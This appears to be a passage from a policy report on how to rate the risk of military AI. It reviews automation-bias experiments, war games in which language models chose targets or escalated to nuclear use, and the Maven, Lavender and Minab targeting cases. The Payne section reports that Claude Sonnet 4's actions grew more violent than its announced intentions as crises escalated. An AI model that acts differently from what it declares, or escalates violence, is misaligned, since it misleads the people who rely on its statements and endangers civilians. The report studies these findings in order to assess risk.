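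The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-founded trust. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. A supplier's exaggerated claims about testing could affect real officers in the same way.

The study also reports algorithm aversion, which it defines as failing to follow correct advice, in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the civilians'. Both figures are probably too high. The paper describes an analysis restricted to rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Yet the cadets' total of 516 rounds is almost exactly what one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice:

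236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% with AI advice ≈ 519

If so, many of the participants classed as averse were right the first time and kept their answer. This doesn't undermine the finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians.

Holbrook's participants gave way much more often than either group, and differences in how the two studies count the rounds explain only part of the gap. People seem much better at resisting a wrong recommendation when they have evidence of their own to check it against. In the easier aircraft rounds, they could compare the visible wings and tail with a guide. In the drone game, the symbol had disappeared, and they had only a memory of an image they had seen for less than a second.

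The largest experiment with soldiers found more distrust of the AI than deference to it. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked heavy collateral damage. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

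This is better evidence about soldiers than an online game with civilians, but the decisions were still simulated. Participants who know researchers are studying their judgement may take more care than an officer with hundreds of target nominations to review. Press reports from Gaza describe human checks that lasted only seconds.

If an explanation makes officers accept more recommendations of every kind, it will increase wrongful strikes as well as correct ones. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can encourage misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs prompted users to verify the output independently. These findings support Panwar's call for explainable AI only if the explanations give officers something to check.

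Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. Similar measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. None of these studies tested these measures on targeting, where they would also slow decisions.

Human review may get worse as a machine becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If engineers halve the error rate of System C and reviewers relax as a result, both e and c fall, and the army gains less than it would if reviewers stayed as careful as before.

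### Uses that officers and the public accept

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied what makes officers trust a military technology, whereas the experiments above measured what people do with advice. In October 2023, he surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, where many future generals and admirals study. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, gives the sample as nearly 100 officers, who volunteered and do not represent the whole military.

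Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology used in a large war against a country of similar strength. The descriptions varied at random in nine features, including purpose, precision, autonomy and civilian deaths. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Because the features varied independently, he could estimate how much each one changed the average rating.

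| Change in the description | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| From strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| From moderate to maximum precision | +0.11 |
| From shared human and machine control to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| From 0–2 civilian deaths to the highest number in the survey | −0.31 |
| From no regulation to international regulation | +0.09 |
| From a medium to a high contribution to the mission | +0.05 |

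Lethality, autonomy and oversight all affected officers' trust in AI, but the number of civilian deaths had the largest effect. This is partly due to the range of deaths used in the survey, since a smaller range would probably have produced a smaller effect. The combination of full autonomy and strikes lowered trust by 0.12. Officers also trusted manually operated AI less than AI under shared control, so they did not always prefer more human control. Whether the technology was used on the ground, in the air or in space made no clear difference, nor did whether a rival country had adopted it.

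Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as those made in a crisis. But the survey described technologies for strikes, intelligence, communications and protection on the battlefield. It is therefore stronger evidence about which technologies officers would accept than about how a general would treat a machine's advice on whether to start a war.

In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. They trusted AI-enabled technologies more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate ones, particularly if these contributed most to the mission. The West Point cadets had more guarded general views of AI. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the opposite was true of the comparable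 civilians.

In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), a February poll for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, 79% of American respondents wanted a human always to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. The share was 81% among both Democrats and Republicans. Three-quarters of respondents said AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight.

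When people in experiments had to weigh human control against other factors, which those questions didn't require, their answers depended more on the circumstances. Lushenko cites a 2023 study by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, in which the risk of misidentifying targets reduced Americans' support for fully autonomous weapons more than any other factor. In an earlier study by Horowitz, support rose when such weapons protected soldiers. Kreps and colleagues found that regulation had no effect on public support, so it seems to matter less to the public than to the officers.

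Public acceptance is relevant to whether a democracy should use a weapon, but it is weak evidence that a safeguard works. In Holbrook's drone game, every participant had the final decision, which 79% of Americans want a human to make, but random advice still made their identifications much less accurate.

### Language models that choose targets

A commander may also receive advice from a large language model. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists several American projects of this kind. One, Thunderforge, is developing AI agents that draft operational plans and simulate their results, with human oversight. The quality of these plans affects how many errors reach the person who approves them.

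Two studies from 2024 set the pattern for this research. Rivera and colleagues had language models run fictional nations in a crisis and found that several tended to escalate. Lamparth and colleagues presented language models and national security experts with a scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their responses depended strongly on how the scenario was framed. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

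Drinkall adapted Rivera's method to study the choice of targets. Each simulation had six unnamed nations, all run by the same model, in a 14-turn air conflict. The setting was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. On each turn, every nation chose three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. A separate prompt summarised the results for the next turn. Drinkall ran 30 simulations each with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1.

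Five of the actions were strikes on military targets, such as airbases. Another five were on "dual-use" targets, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. The last five were on places that Drinkall classes as purely civilian: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. He counts any of these last five strikes as an apparent breach of the duty of distinction. A dual-use strike may be lawful, but it requires careful assessment of proportionality and precautions.

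He also gave each dual-use and civilian target an expected number of civilian casualties, based on the average of three real attacks from the past decade. The values run from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. If a model struck a railway station (30) and a refugee camp (86), its average would be 58. Military targets have no assigned casualty value, and strikes on them don't enter the average.

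| Result | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | About 67% | About 33% | About 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average expected casualties per dual-use or civilian strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| The same average, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

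LLaMA-3.1 was significantly more likely than either of the other models to strike a civilian target at least once, but it differed significantly only from Gemini-2.5 in the number of strikes on civilian targets. The region had little effect on civilian strikes, and the models did not differ significantly in strikes on dual-use targets. Expected casualties per strike rose during the conflict for all three models, so a test that stopped after a few turns would have made them look safer.

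The models largely avoided civilian targets. In each simulation, six nations chose three actions on each of 14 turns, making 252 choices. Random selection from the list would produce about 42 civilian strikes per simulation, whereas LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47, or 1.4% of choices. Even at that rate, two-thirds of its simulations included a civilian strike.

Drinkall warns that the set-up may have encouraged violence, because half of the available actions were strikes. The study had no human comparison group, and he doesn't present the results as a prediction of what a model specially adapted for military use would do. Since the same model ran all six nations, one attack on a city could also provoke others, so the number of such attacks is a poor measure of how readily a model would suggest the first one.

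The differences between models matter more than the exact rates. Under identical conditions, one of the three models struck civilian targets nearly four times as often as another, yet an official who classifies a planning tool only by its function would put all three in the same tier.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose from about 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and announced an intention that did not have to match the action. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

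| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Games in which it threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, both times through a simulated accident |

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for use on or near the battlefield, while strategic strikes target the enemy's homeland. Only Gemini 3 Flash deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and only once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, even when losing. The mildest action the models took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

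GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. Even so, an evaluator who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have described it as cautious.

At low levels of escalation, Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched its announced intentions 84% of the time. At higher levels, most of its actions were more violent than it had announced. A model's good record in routine situations may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour in a crisis. Claude announced its intentions to an opponent in a game that allowed bluffing, so the results don't show that it would mislead its own commander.

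Payne's study had no human players, so it can't show whether political leaders would have done better. Comparing his results with Drinkall's can't establish a trend either, because the two games offered different actions and rewards. Developers have released stronger models since both studies, and these might behave better or worse. An army would need to test the exact model version it intended to use, with its own instructions and data.

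### What human approval is worth

A commander might object that these experiments don't resemble real command, where officers have legal advisers, other analysts and rules of engagement, and must live with the consequences of a mistake. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, supports part of this objection, finding that most research on trust in AI uses simulated systems and that the results may not carry over to real ones.

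The objection is a good reason not to treat 8% or 67% as the error rate of a real headquarters, but it doesn't show that real officers would do better. Accountability may make them more careful, but fatigue and a long queue of targets could have the opposite effect. Kahn and colleagues add that an army could cause overreliance through its own procedures, by telling staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case even an officer with no automation bias would approve bad recommendations.

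Experiments are more useful for comparing working conditions than for predicting exact rates. The contrast between the aircraft and drone tasks suggests that a reviewer's access to independent evidence matters a lot. A mechanic using System A can open the engine, and an analyst using System B can look at both satellite images. An officer using System C may see only a score and the phone and movement data that produced it, which is closer to the drone task. With System D, nobody can check anything once the radio link is lost.

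"A human approves each strike" is therefore too vague to establish that a use is low-risk. It would mean more if a ministry also specified what evidence the reviewer must have, how long a review must take and who can reject a nomination without penalty. Suppose System C makes 50 wrong nominations in a campaign. If officers accepted them as often as the cadets followed wrong advice, about four wrongful strikes would result. If officers deferred as often as Holbrook's participants did when the robot disagreed, the total would be about 29 to 34. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but the official description of the safeguard would be the same in both cases.

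An army could measure how often its own officers reject false target nominations by adding known false ones to the queue during exercises. It could add correct warnings about civilians to the same exercises to measure how often officers ignore them.

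## The record of AI decision support in targeting

Armed forces have used AI decision support in real targeting for almost a decade. Journalists and researchers have learned most about Project Maven in the United States, the Israeli systems Gospel and Lavender in Gaza, and the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. In each case, officials say that people made the decisions to attack. On Panwar's and Shanahan's scales, the software would therefore rank below any AI-enabled weapon, unless it was connected directly to one.

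### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. The first software marked and labelled objects in that video. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the team, said that year the software would cover 38 classes of object that mattered in the fight against Islamic State. An analyst could check a label by looking at the same video.

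Palantir's Maven Smart System helps with most of the steps of targeting, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). It combines satellite images, radar and reports from human sources to help analysts find and identify things, while language models such as Anthropic's Claude summarise documents. It can then suggest targets and help staff rank them. Once staff have chosen a target, it helps them work out the munitions and fuel for the strike. Planners do all this in one program, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior American officials confirmed two of these uses in the Iran campaign: identifying top-priority targets and helping to choose weapons.

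Published accuracy figures are old and low. According to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Image recognition has improved since then, but even perfect object identification would reveal little about wrongful strikes, because a detector can correctly label a building without identifying who is inside.

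The figures on speed and staffing are more impressive. In the same Bloomberg report, *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Manson, 2024), a targeting officer estimated that he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could match the output of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps developed this way of working largely through exercises, so the comparison with a real invasion is rough.

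### Speed and scale as a criterion

These figures suggest a criterion that most of the official schemes leave out. Speed is how quickly a force moves from nominating a target to attacking it, and scale is how many targets it handles. Both affect the time that people can spend looking for errors:

review time per target = reviewers × hours each works ÷ number of targets

If a targeting cell handles 100 targets a day and everyone works ten hours, a staff of 2,000 can spend 200 person-hours on each target, while a staff of 20 can spend two. Much of the lost work may have been copying coordinates between programs, which protected no one. But a commander could also cut the checks that do protect people, because both kinds of work look like delay.

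The officer who approved 80 targets an hour had 45 seconds for each, down from two minutes. That may be enough time to confirm that colleagues have done their work, but it is not enough to redo it. An assessor therefore needs to know how much time the whole staff spends on independent checks, as well as how long the last person takes to approve a target.

One risk rating at the start of a programme is not enough, because a system's role can change, as Maven's did when it began to suggest targets. An official assessing its role in targeting would have raised the rating at that point, but one assessing only its autonomy would have had no reason to raise it at any time between 2017 and 2026, because a person still approved each strike.

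### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli military has used separate systems to nominate places and, according to press reports, people as targets. The Gospel recommends mostly buildings and other structures, and the military has publicly described it as a tool that quickly recommends targets for an analyst to check. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in a 2023 interview with the Israeli news site Ynet that a machine had generated 100 targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, compared with about 50 a year previously.

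Most of what is public about Lavender comes from Abraham (2024), who interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call. The officers said that engineers gave the software data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that it searched for people with similar characteristics. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Belonging to a messaging group with a known militant could raise someone's score, as could changing phones or addresses often.

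Someone has to choose a cut-off before such a score determines who is a target. Abraham's sources said that the cut-off changed and that commanders pressed for more targets. At its peak, the system had marked about 37,000 people.

The sources also said that officers had checked a sample of several hundred marked people and found that about 90% were linked to Hamas. If that share held for all 37,000, about 3,700 had no such link. The number of civilians could be higher. One source said that the training data included civil defence workers employed by the Hamas-run government, who are generally civilians under humanitarian law. If the officers used an equally loose definition when checking the sample, they would have counted any civil defence workers in it as correctly marked.

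Human review could catch few such errors if the sources described it correctly. They said that an officer often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women. This check would catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake but would miss almost every innocent man. Reviewing all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours. At half an hour each, it would take 18,500 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for nine people.

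Two other decisions made errors deadlier. According to the sources, other software signalled when a man marked as a target had entered his home, so strikes often hit him while he was with his family. They also said that in the early weeks of the war, the military allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Because people set that limit as a policy, an assessor who examined only Lavender's code and data would not have found it.

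The Israeli military denied much of this. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is a terrorist, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that commanders assess proportionality for each strike. A 2023 lecture makes the first denial harder to accept. In a recording that The Guardian reported on in 2024, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool that ranks people by similarity to known militants. He added that people make the decisions.

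Part of the dispute is about words, because a database can also rank people and officers can treat the ranking as a target list. Whether officers spent 20 seconds on a check or conducted a full examination is a factual question that logs of the reviews could settle, but outsiders do not have them. Six sources agree on the main points, which is good evidence that at least some units worked this way, but weaker evidence about the whole military or the later stages of the war.

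The clearest warning before the war would have been the software's role in targeting, since it singled out individuals for lethal attack. Questions about the data would have revealed the loose labels in the training set. Comparing the number of names with the number of analysts would have shown that speed and scale were also a concern. A test for autonomy would have found no problem, because an officer approved every name.

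### Minab: the public evidence

On the first morning of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that news of the bombing of Tehran reached the school at about 9:40. Staff called parents to fetch their children, but some pupils were still waiting when the missiles struck. The attack hit at least five buildings in a compound that also contained a Revolutionary Guard base.

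The school building was once part of the base. Satellite images that The New York Times (2026) examined show that a fence separated the two by 2016. Over time, watchtowers near the building were removed, three public entrances opened, and a sports field and brightly painted walls were added.

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility for the strike, though the evidence that it was responsible is strong. It is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawk cruise missiles, and a verified video shows one hitting the base beside the school. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, conceded on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump first blamed Iran. He later said it was "possible" that old intelligence or an American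 mistake had led to the strike, but doubted that any report could be conclusive.

A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that two American cruise missiles had hit the school, as EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports. In March, Just Security, an American legal journal, had described three strikes. The Associated Press could not verify the number of strikes.

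The death toll also varies:

| Who counted | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| Airwars, a group in London that records civilian casualties | 157 to 168 | At least 123 |
| Iranian officials in early March | At least 175 | Most |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported in July | 182 | 168 |

Airwars has the most transparent count, because it identified 157 of the dead by name. The Associated Press reported that Iranian state media had earlier given 168 as the total deaths, so the highest figure may come from mistaking that total for the number of children killed. Iran's government used the deaths in its propaganda and restricted reporting, which is a reason to treat its numbers with care. Even the lowest count makes Minab one of the deadliest American attacks on civilians in decades.

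The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but accounts of its report quote different offences. EconoTimes quotes the crime of attacking a civilian object, while Shalev quotes that of launching an indiscriminate attack. Human Rights Watch (2026) had argued in March that the strike "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake" because the military must take all feasible precautions, an argument that doesn't depend on whether AI played any part.

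### Minab: how the school stayed on the target list

Most of the other details come from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has not published its investigation. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps to develop targets, had passed on a record listing the school building as a military target. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used that record to create the coordinates for the strike. Intelligence officers are expected to check old DIA records against newer images from another agency. Investigators did not yet know why nobody had checked this one.

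An American official told Associated Press that an analyst had identified the school as early as about 2019, but that the discovery had not spread widely enough among the agencies and military staffs. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, attributes the failure partly to systems that did not exchange data. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site but that its findings never reached the targeting database.

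In Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, sources describe database alerts that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. They say senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. If this is right, the software displayed the problem, but commanders were free to ignore it.

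Two further safeguards were weak. The Pentagon keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected places. Wes Bryant, who worked at its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 2024, told Associated Press that staff there knew the list was out of date, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to the centre stopped its work to update it. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's investigation of September 2026 found that civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the school site before the strike, and linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

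### Whether AI contributed at Minab

In March, officials blamed people for the error and told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, said the base had probably been on a target list that people had compiled over decades. Reviewers should have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. If they had noticed an anomaly, they could have asked for computer vision to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. In this account, the disaster happened because the military used too little AI.

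Later accounts assign AI a larger role. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that the outdated record entered the Maven Smart System, which then listed the school among its recommended targets for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) also lists overreliance on AI among the reported causes, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings.

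Both accounts can be partly true. The March sources were mainly explaining how a school came to be listed as a base, and the later ones were explaining why nobody removed it. A person could have created the wrong record, and a recommendation from Maven could then have made it look recently checked. People in the experiments on automation bias made a similar mistake when they followed wrong advice. But the accounts conflict on whether the technology contributed at all. Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight on this point because they took part in the review and most of the March statements came before investigators had finished their work. However, all of them were anonymous, and officials may have had reasons to shift blame towards a machine or away from a prized programme.

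None of the evidence indicates that Maven ordered or carried out the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that the attack did not necessarily use the part of Maven that runs on Claude.

The Pentagon could resolve much of this by publishing its report. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, and Central Command has held it since. Cohen's sources said that leaders had not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which DIA analysts study all the intelligence on a strike. Another American official told him that the investigation was meant to replace that stage and the delay came from failures going back years. Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date by 26 October.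 The report was still unpublished on 26 November.

### Which criterion would have warned of Minab

Data was the clearest warning sign, because the record was out of date. Before the war, an official who knew nothing about the school could have spotted the problem by asking how many entries on the target list nobody had checked in the past year. Maven's level of autonomy would again have given no warning. Its role in targeting would have identified it as sensitive software, but would not have shown which of its thousands of entries were wrong.

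The speed and scale of the strikes made the old data more dangerous. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor. The first day's pace was about one target every 86 seconds. Planners had prepared many of the targets in advance, so this figure does not measure how long anyone spent on each one, but it shows how much stale intelligence staff would have had to update at once.

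Fifty reviewers could spend an hour on each of 1,000 targets if each reviewer worked 20 of the 48 hours before an attack. An hour is too short for a complicated site, but a reviewer checking the Minab site would have needed only a recent satellite image or a web search. Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. The New York Times reports that the intelligence agencies have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts working with the military commands. The lack of checks may therefore have been due more to a decision to go ahead without them than to a shortage of people.

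Commanders must also weigh the benefits of speed. Cooper said in March that AI helped leaders make smarter decisions faster than the enemy could react. By July, according to officials cited by Axios, he was warning Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. The war had not ended by late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. A fast opening attack can still save a force's own soldiers if it destroys missiles before the enemy can launch them, but that argument is much weaker for attacking a fixed building that nobody had checked for years.

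A bipartisan congressional bill from July would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years after enactment (Axios, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, 2026). The Minab strike shows a gap in this requirement, because the DIA's record was itself a non-AI source and an officer could have found that it matched Maven's recommendation. A useful second source has to be recent and independent of the first, whether or not it uses AI. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

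### Whether such tools can reduce civilian harm

Minab is also the best argument for using more software in targeting. A program that compares satellite images from different years could have flagged the new fence, entrances and sports field, and one that searches public websites could have found the school. Fatigue would not affect either program, even after 900 targets. If CNN's sources are right, a surveillance tool detected the changes, and the failure was that its findings did not reach the people who chose the targets.

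The Pentagon and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Analysts also receive more intelligence from public sources. But Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so a wrong entry can remain there until a person changes it. More warnings will also help little if commanders can bypass them, as they reportedly did in February.

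Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. In his view, armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so suppliers don't build them. This suggests that whether the technology protects or endangers civilians could depend on what the buyer orders.

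There is little field evidence that AI decision support has protected civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased when the technology arrived, and it found no evidence that AI had reduced that harm. The timing does not prove that AI caused the increase, because President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in 2017, which could have increased harm with any technology.

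Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which can cause terrible accidents and still crash less often than human drivers. The comparison is useful because it focuses on how often errors happen rather than on a single accident. But car companies can count crashes per mile, and safer cars don't usually lead to many more journeys. Automation does make many more strikes possible, as Albergotti acknowledges.

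### What the cases imply for the risk class

The cases give good reason not to place decision support in a lower risk class automatically. Software that nominates targets can contribute to mass civilian deaths even when a person approves each attack. A lower class still makes sense for a tool like the first version of Maven if analysts have time to compare its labels with the video. A system that nominates people, or hundreds of buildings a day, needs review at least as strict as the review for many weapons.

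The three cases are not enough to conclude that decision support is more dangerous than autonomous weapons. They are a poor guide to how often such tools fail, because reporters investigate a strike on a school but rarely hear of a strike that software helped to prevent. Secrecy makes the sample worse. Early in the Iran war, Mike Rogers, the chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said he did not have detailed enough information to know whether a person always approved strikes, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*.

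The record lacks a comparison with the same campaign fought without AI. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade gives some idea of the baseline. The CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed the CIA had verified the target. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were spread thin, and that this was the only target the CIA had nominated in that war. Old data and misplaced trust were enough to cause a disaster without AI or a long queue of targets. With 13,000 targets in a month, an uncaught error in one of every 1,000 records would lead to 13 wrongful strikes.

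## The record of weapons that select their own targets

No public evidence shows that weapons that select their own targets have a worse record than Maven, Gospel or Lavender, though they should have one if autonomy were the main danger. But most of the older self-targeting weapons were used in narrow settings, and outsiders know little about the newer ones.

### Automatic air defence and the Patriot shootdowns

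Air-defence crews have used automatic weapons for decades, because missiles can arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of the response. In Patriot's automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the logic of this mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American defence against nuclear missiles. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on Army air defence for more than 35 years.

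Safeguard was designed for use at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when commanders would have tolerated a high risk of error. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley calls its automatic logic "brittle" in that airspace, meaning that it handles unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but came to rely on it after Patriot engaged Iraqi Scud missiles that way in 1991.

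During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage to coalition forces. But according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriots also fired on two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) attributes this partly to very broad criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq.

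The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and few ways to check the aircraft's identity. Their equipment sent the aircraft an encrypted challenge that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer, probably because a power failure had disabled its transponder without warning the airmen. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. They were also monitoring up to 50 tracks, FlightGlobal reports.

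The British inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited. But the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system, and had not focused their training on false alarms. The crew launched the missile themselves, but they acted on a wrong label that they could hardly check, much as an officer might with a nomination from System C.

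The second shootdown, of a US Navy F/A-18 in April, may have been closer to an autonomous attack. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before launch. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. According to Hawley, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, and the first available launcher fired automatically. Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, writes instead that the system recommended the target and an operator approved it, even though available information indicated that it was not a missile.

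Both men were well placed to know, since Hawley led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns and Lewis briefed the Defense Science Board's task force. The board published only a summary of its report, and the summary does not settle which of them is right. If Hawley is right, someone started an attack without realising it, which a clearer display might have prevented. On Lewis's account, the operator needed to be more willing to question the machine.

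The board found several causes. The identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and air-defence systems shared too little data. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The board recommended giving operators more control.

A simple formula shows why the number of friendly aircraft mattered:

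expected wrongful attacks = n × f

The expected number of mistaken attacks is the number of harmless objects a weapon encounters multiplied by the chance that it attacks any one of them. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one per 20,500. At the same error rate, the expected number in 400 sorties would have been only 0.02. But the two shootdowns were also 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements, so an army could describe the same performance as nearly perfect or as alarming.

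People also make such mistakes without an automatic mode. In the same war, the pilot of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, examines three cases, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, in which crews fired missiles that shot down airliners.

### Drones that finish the attack

Drones in Ukraine operate on a more varied battlefield. Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. Jamming can cut the radio link just before impact, so engineers have automated the last part of the flight, as in System D.

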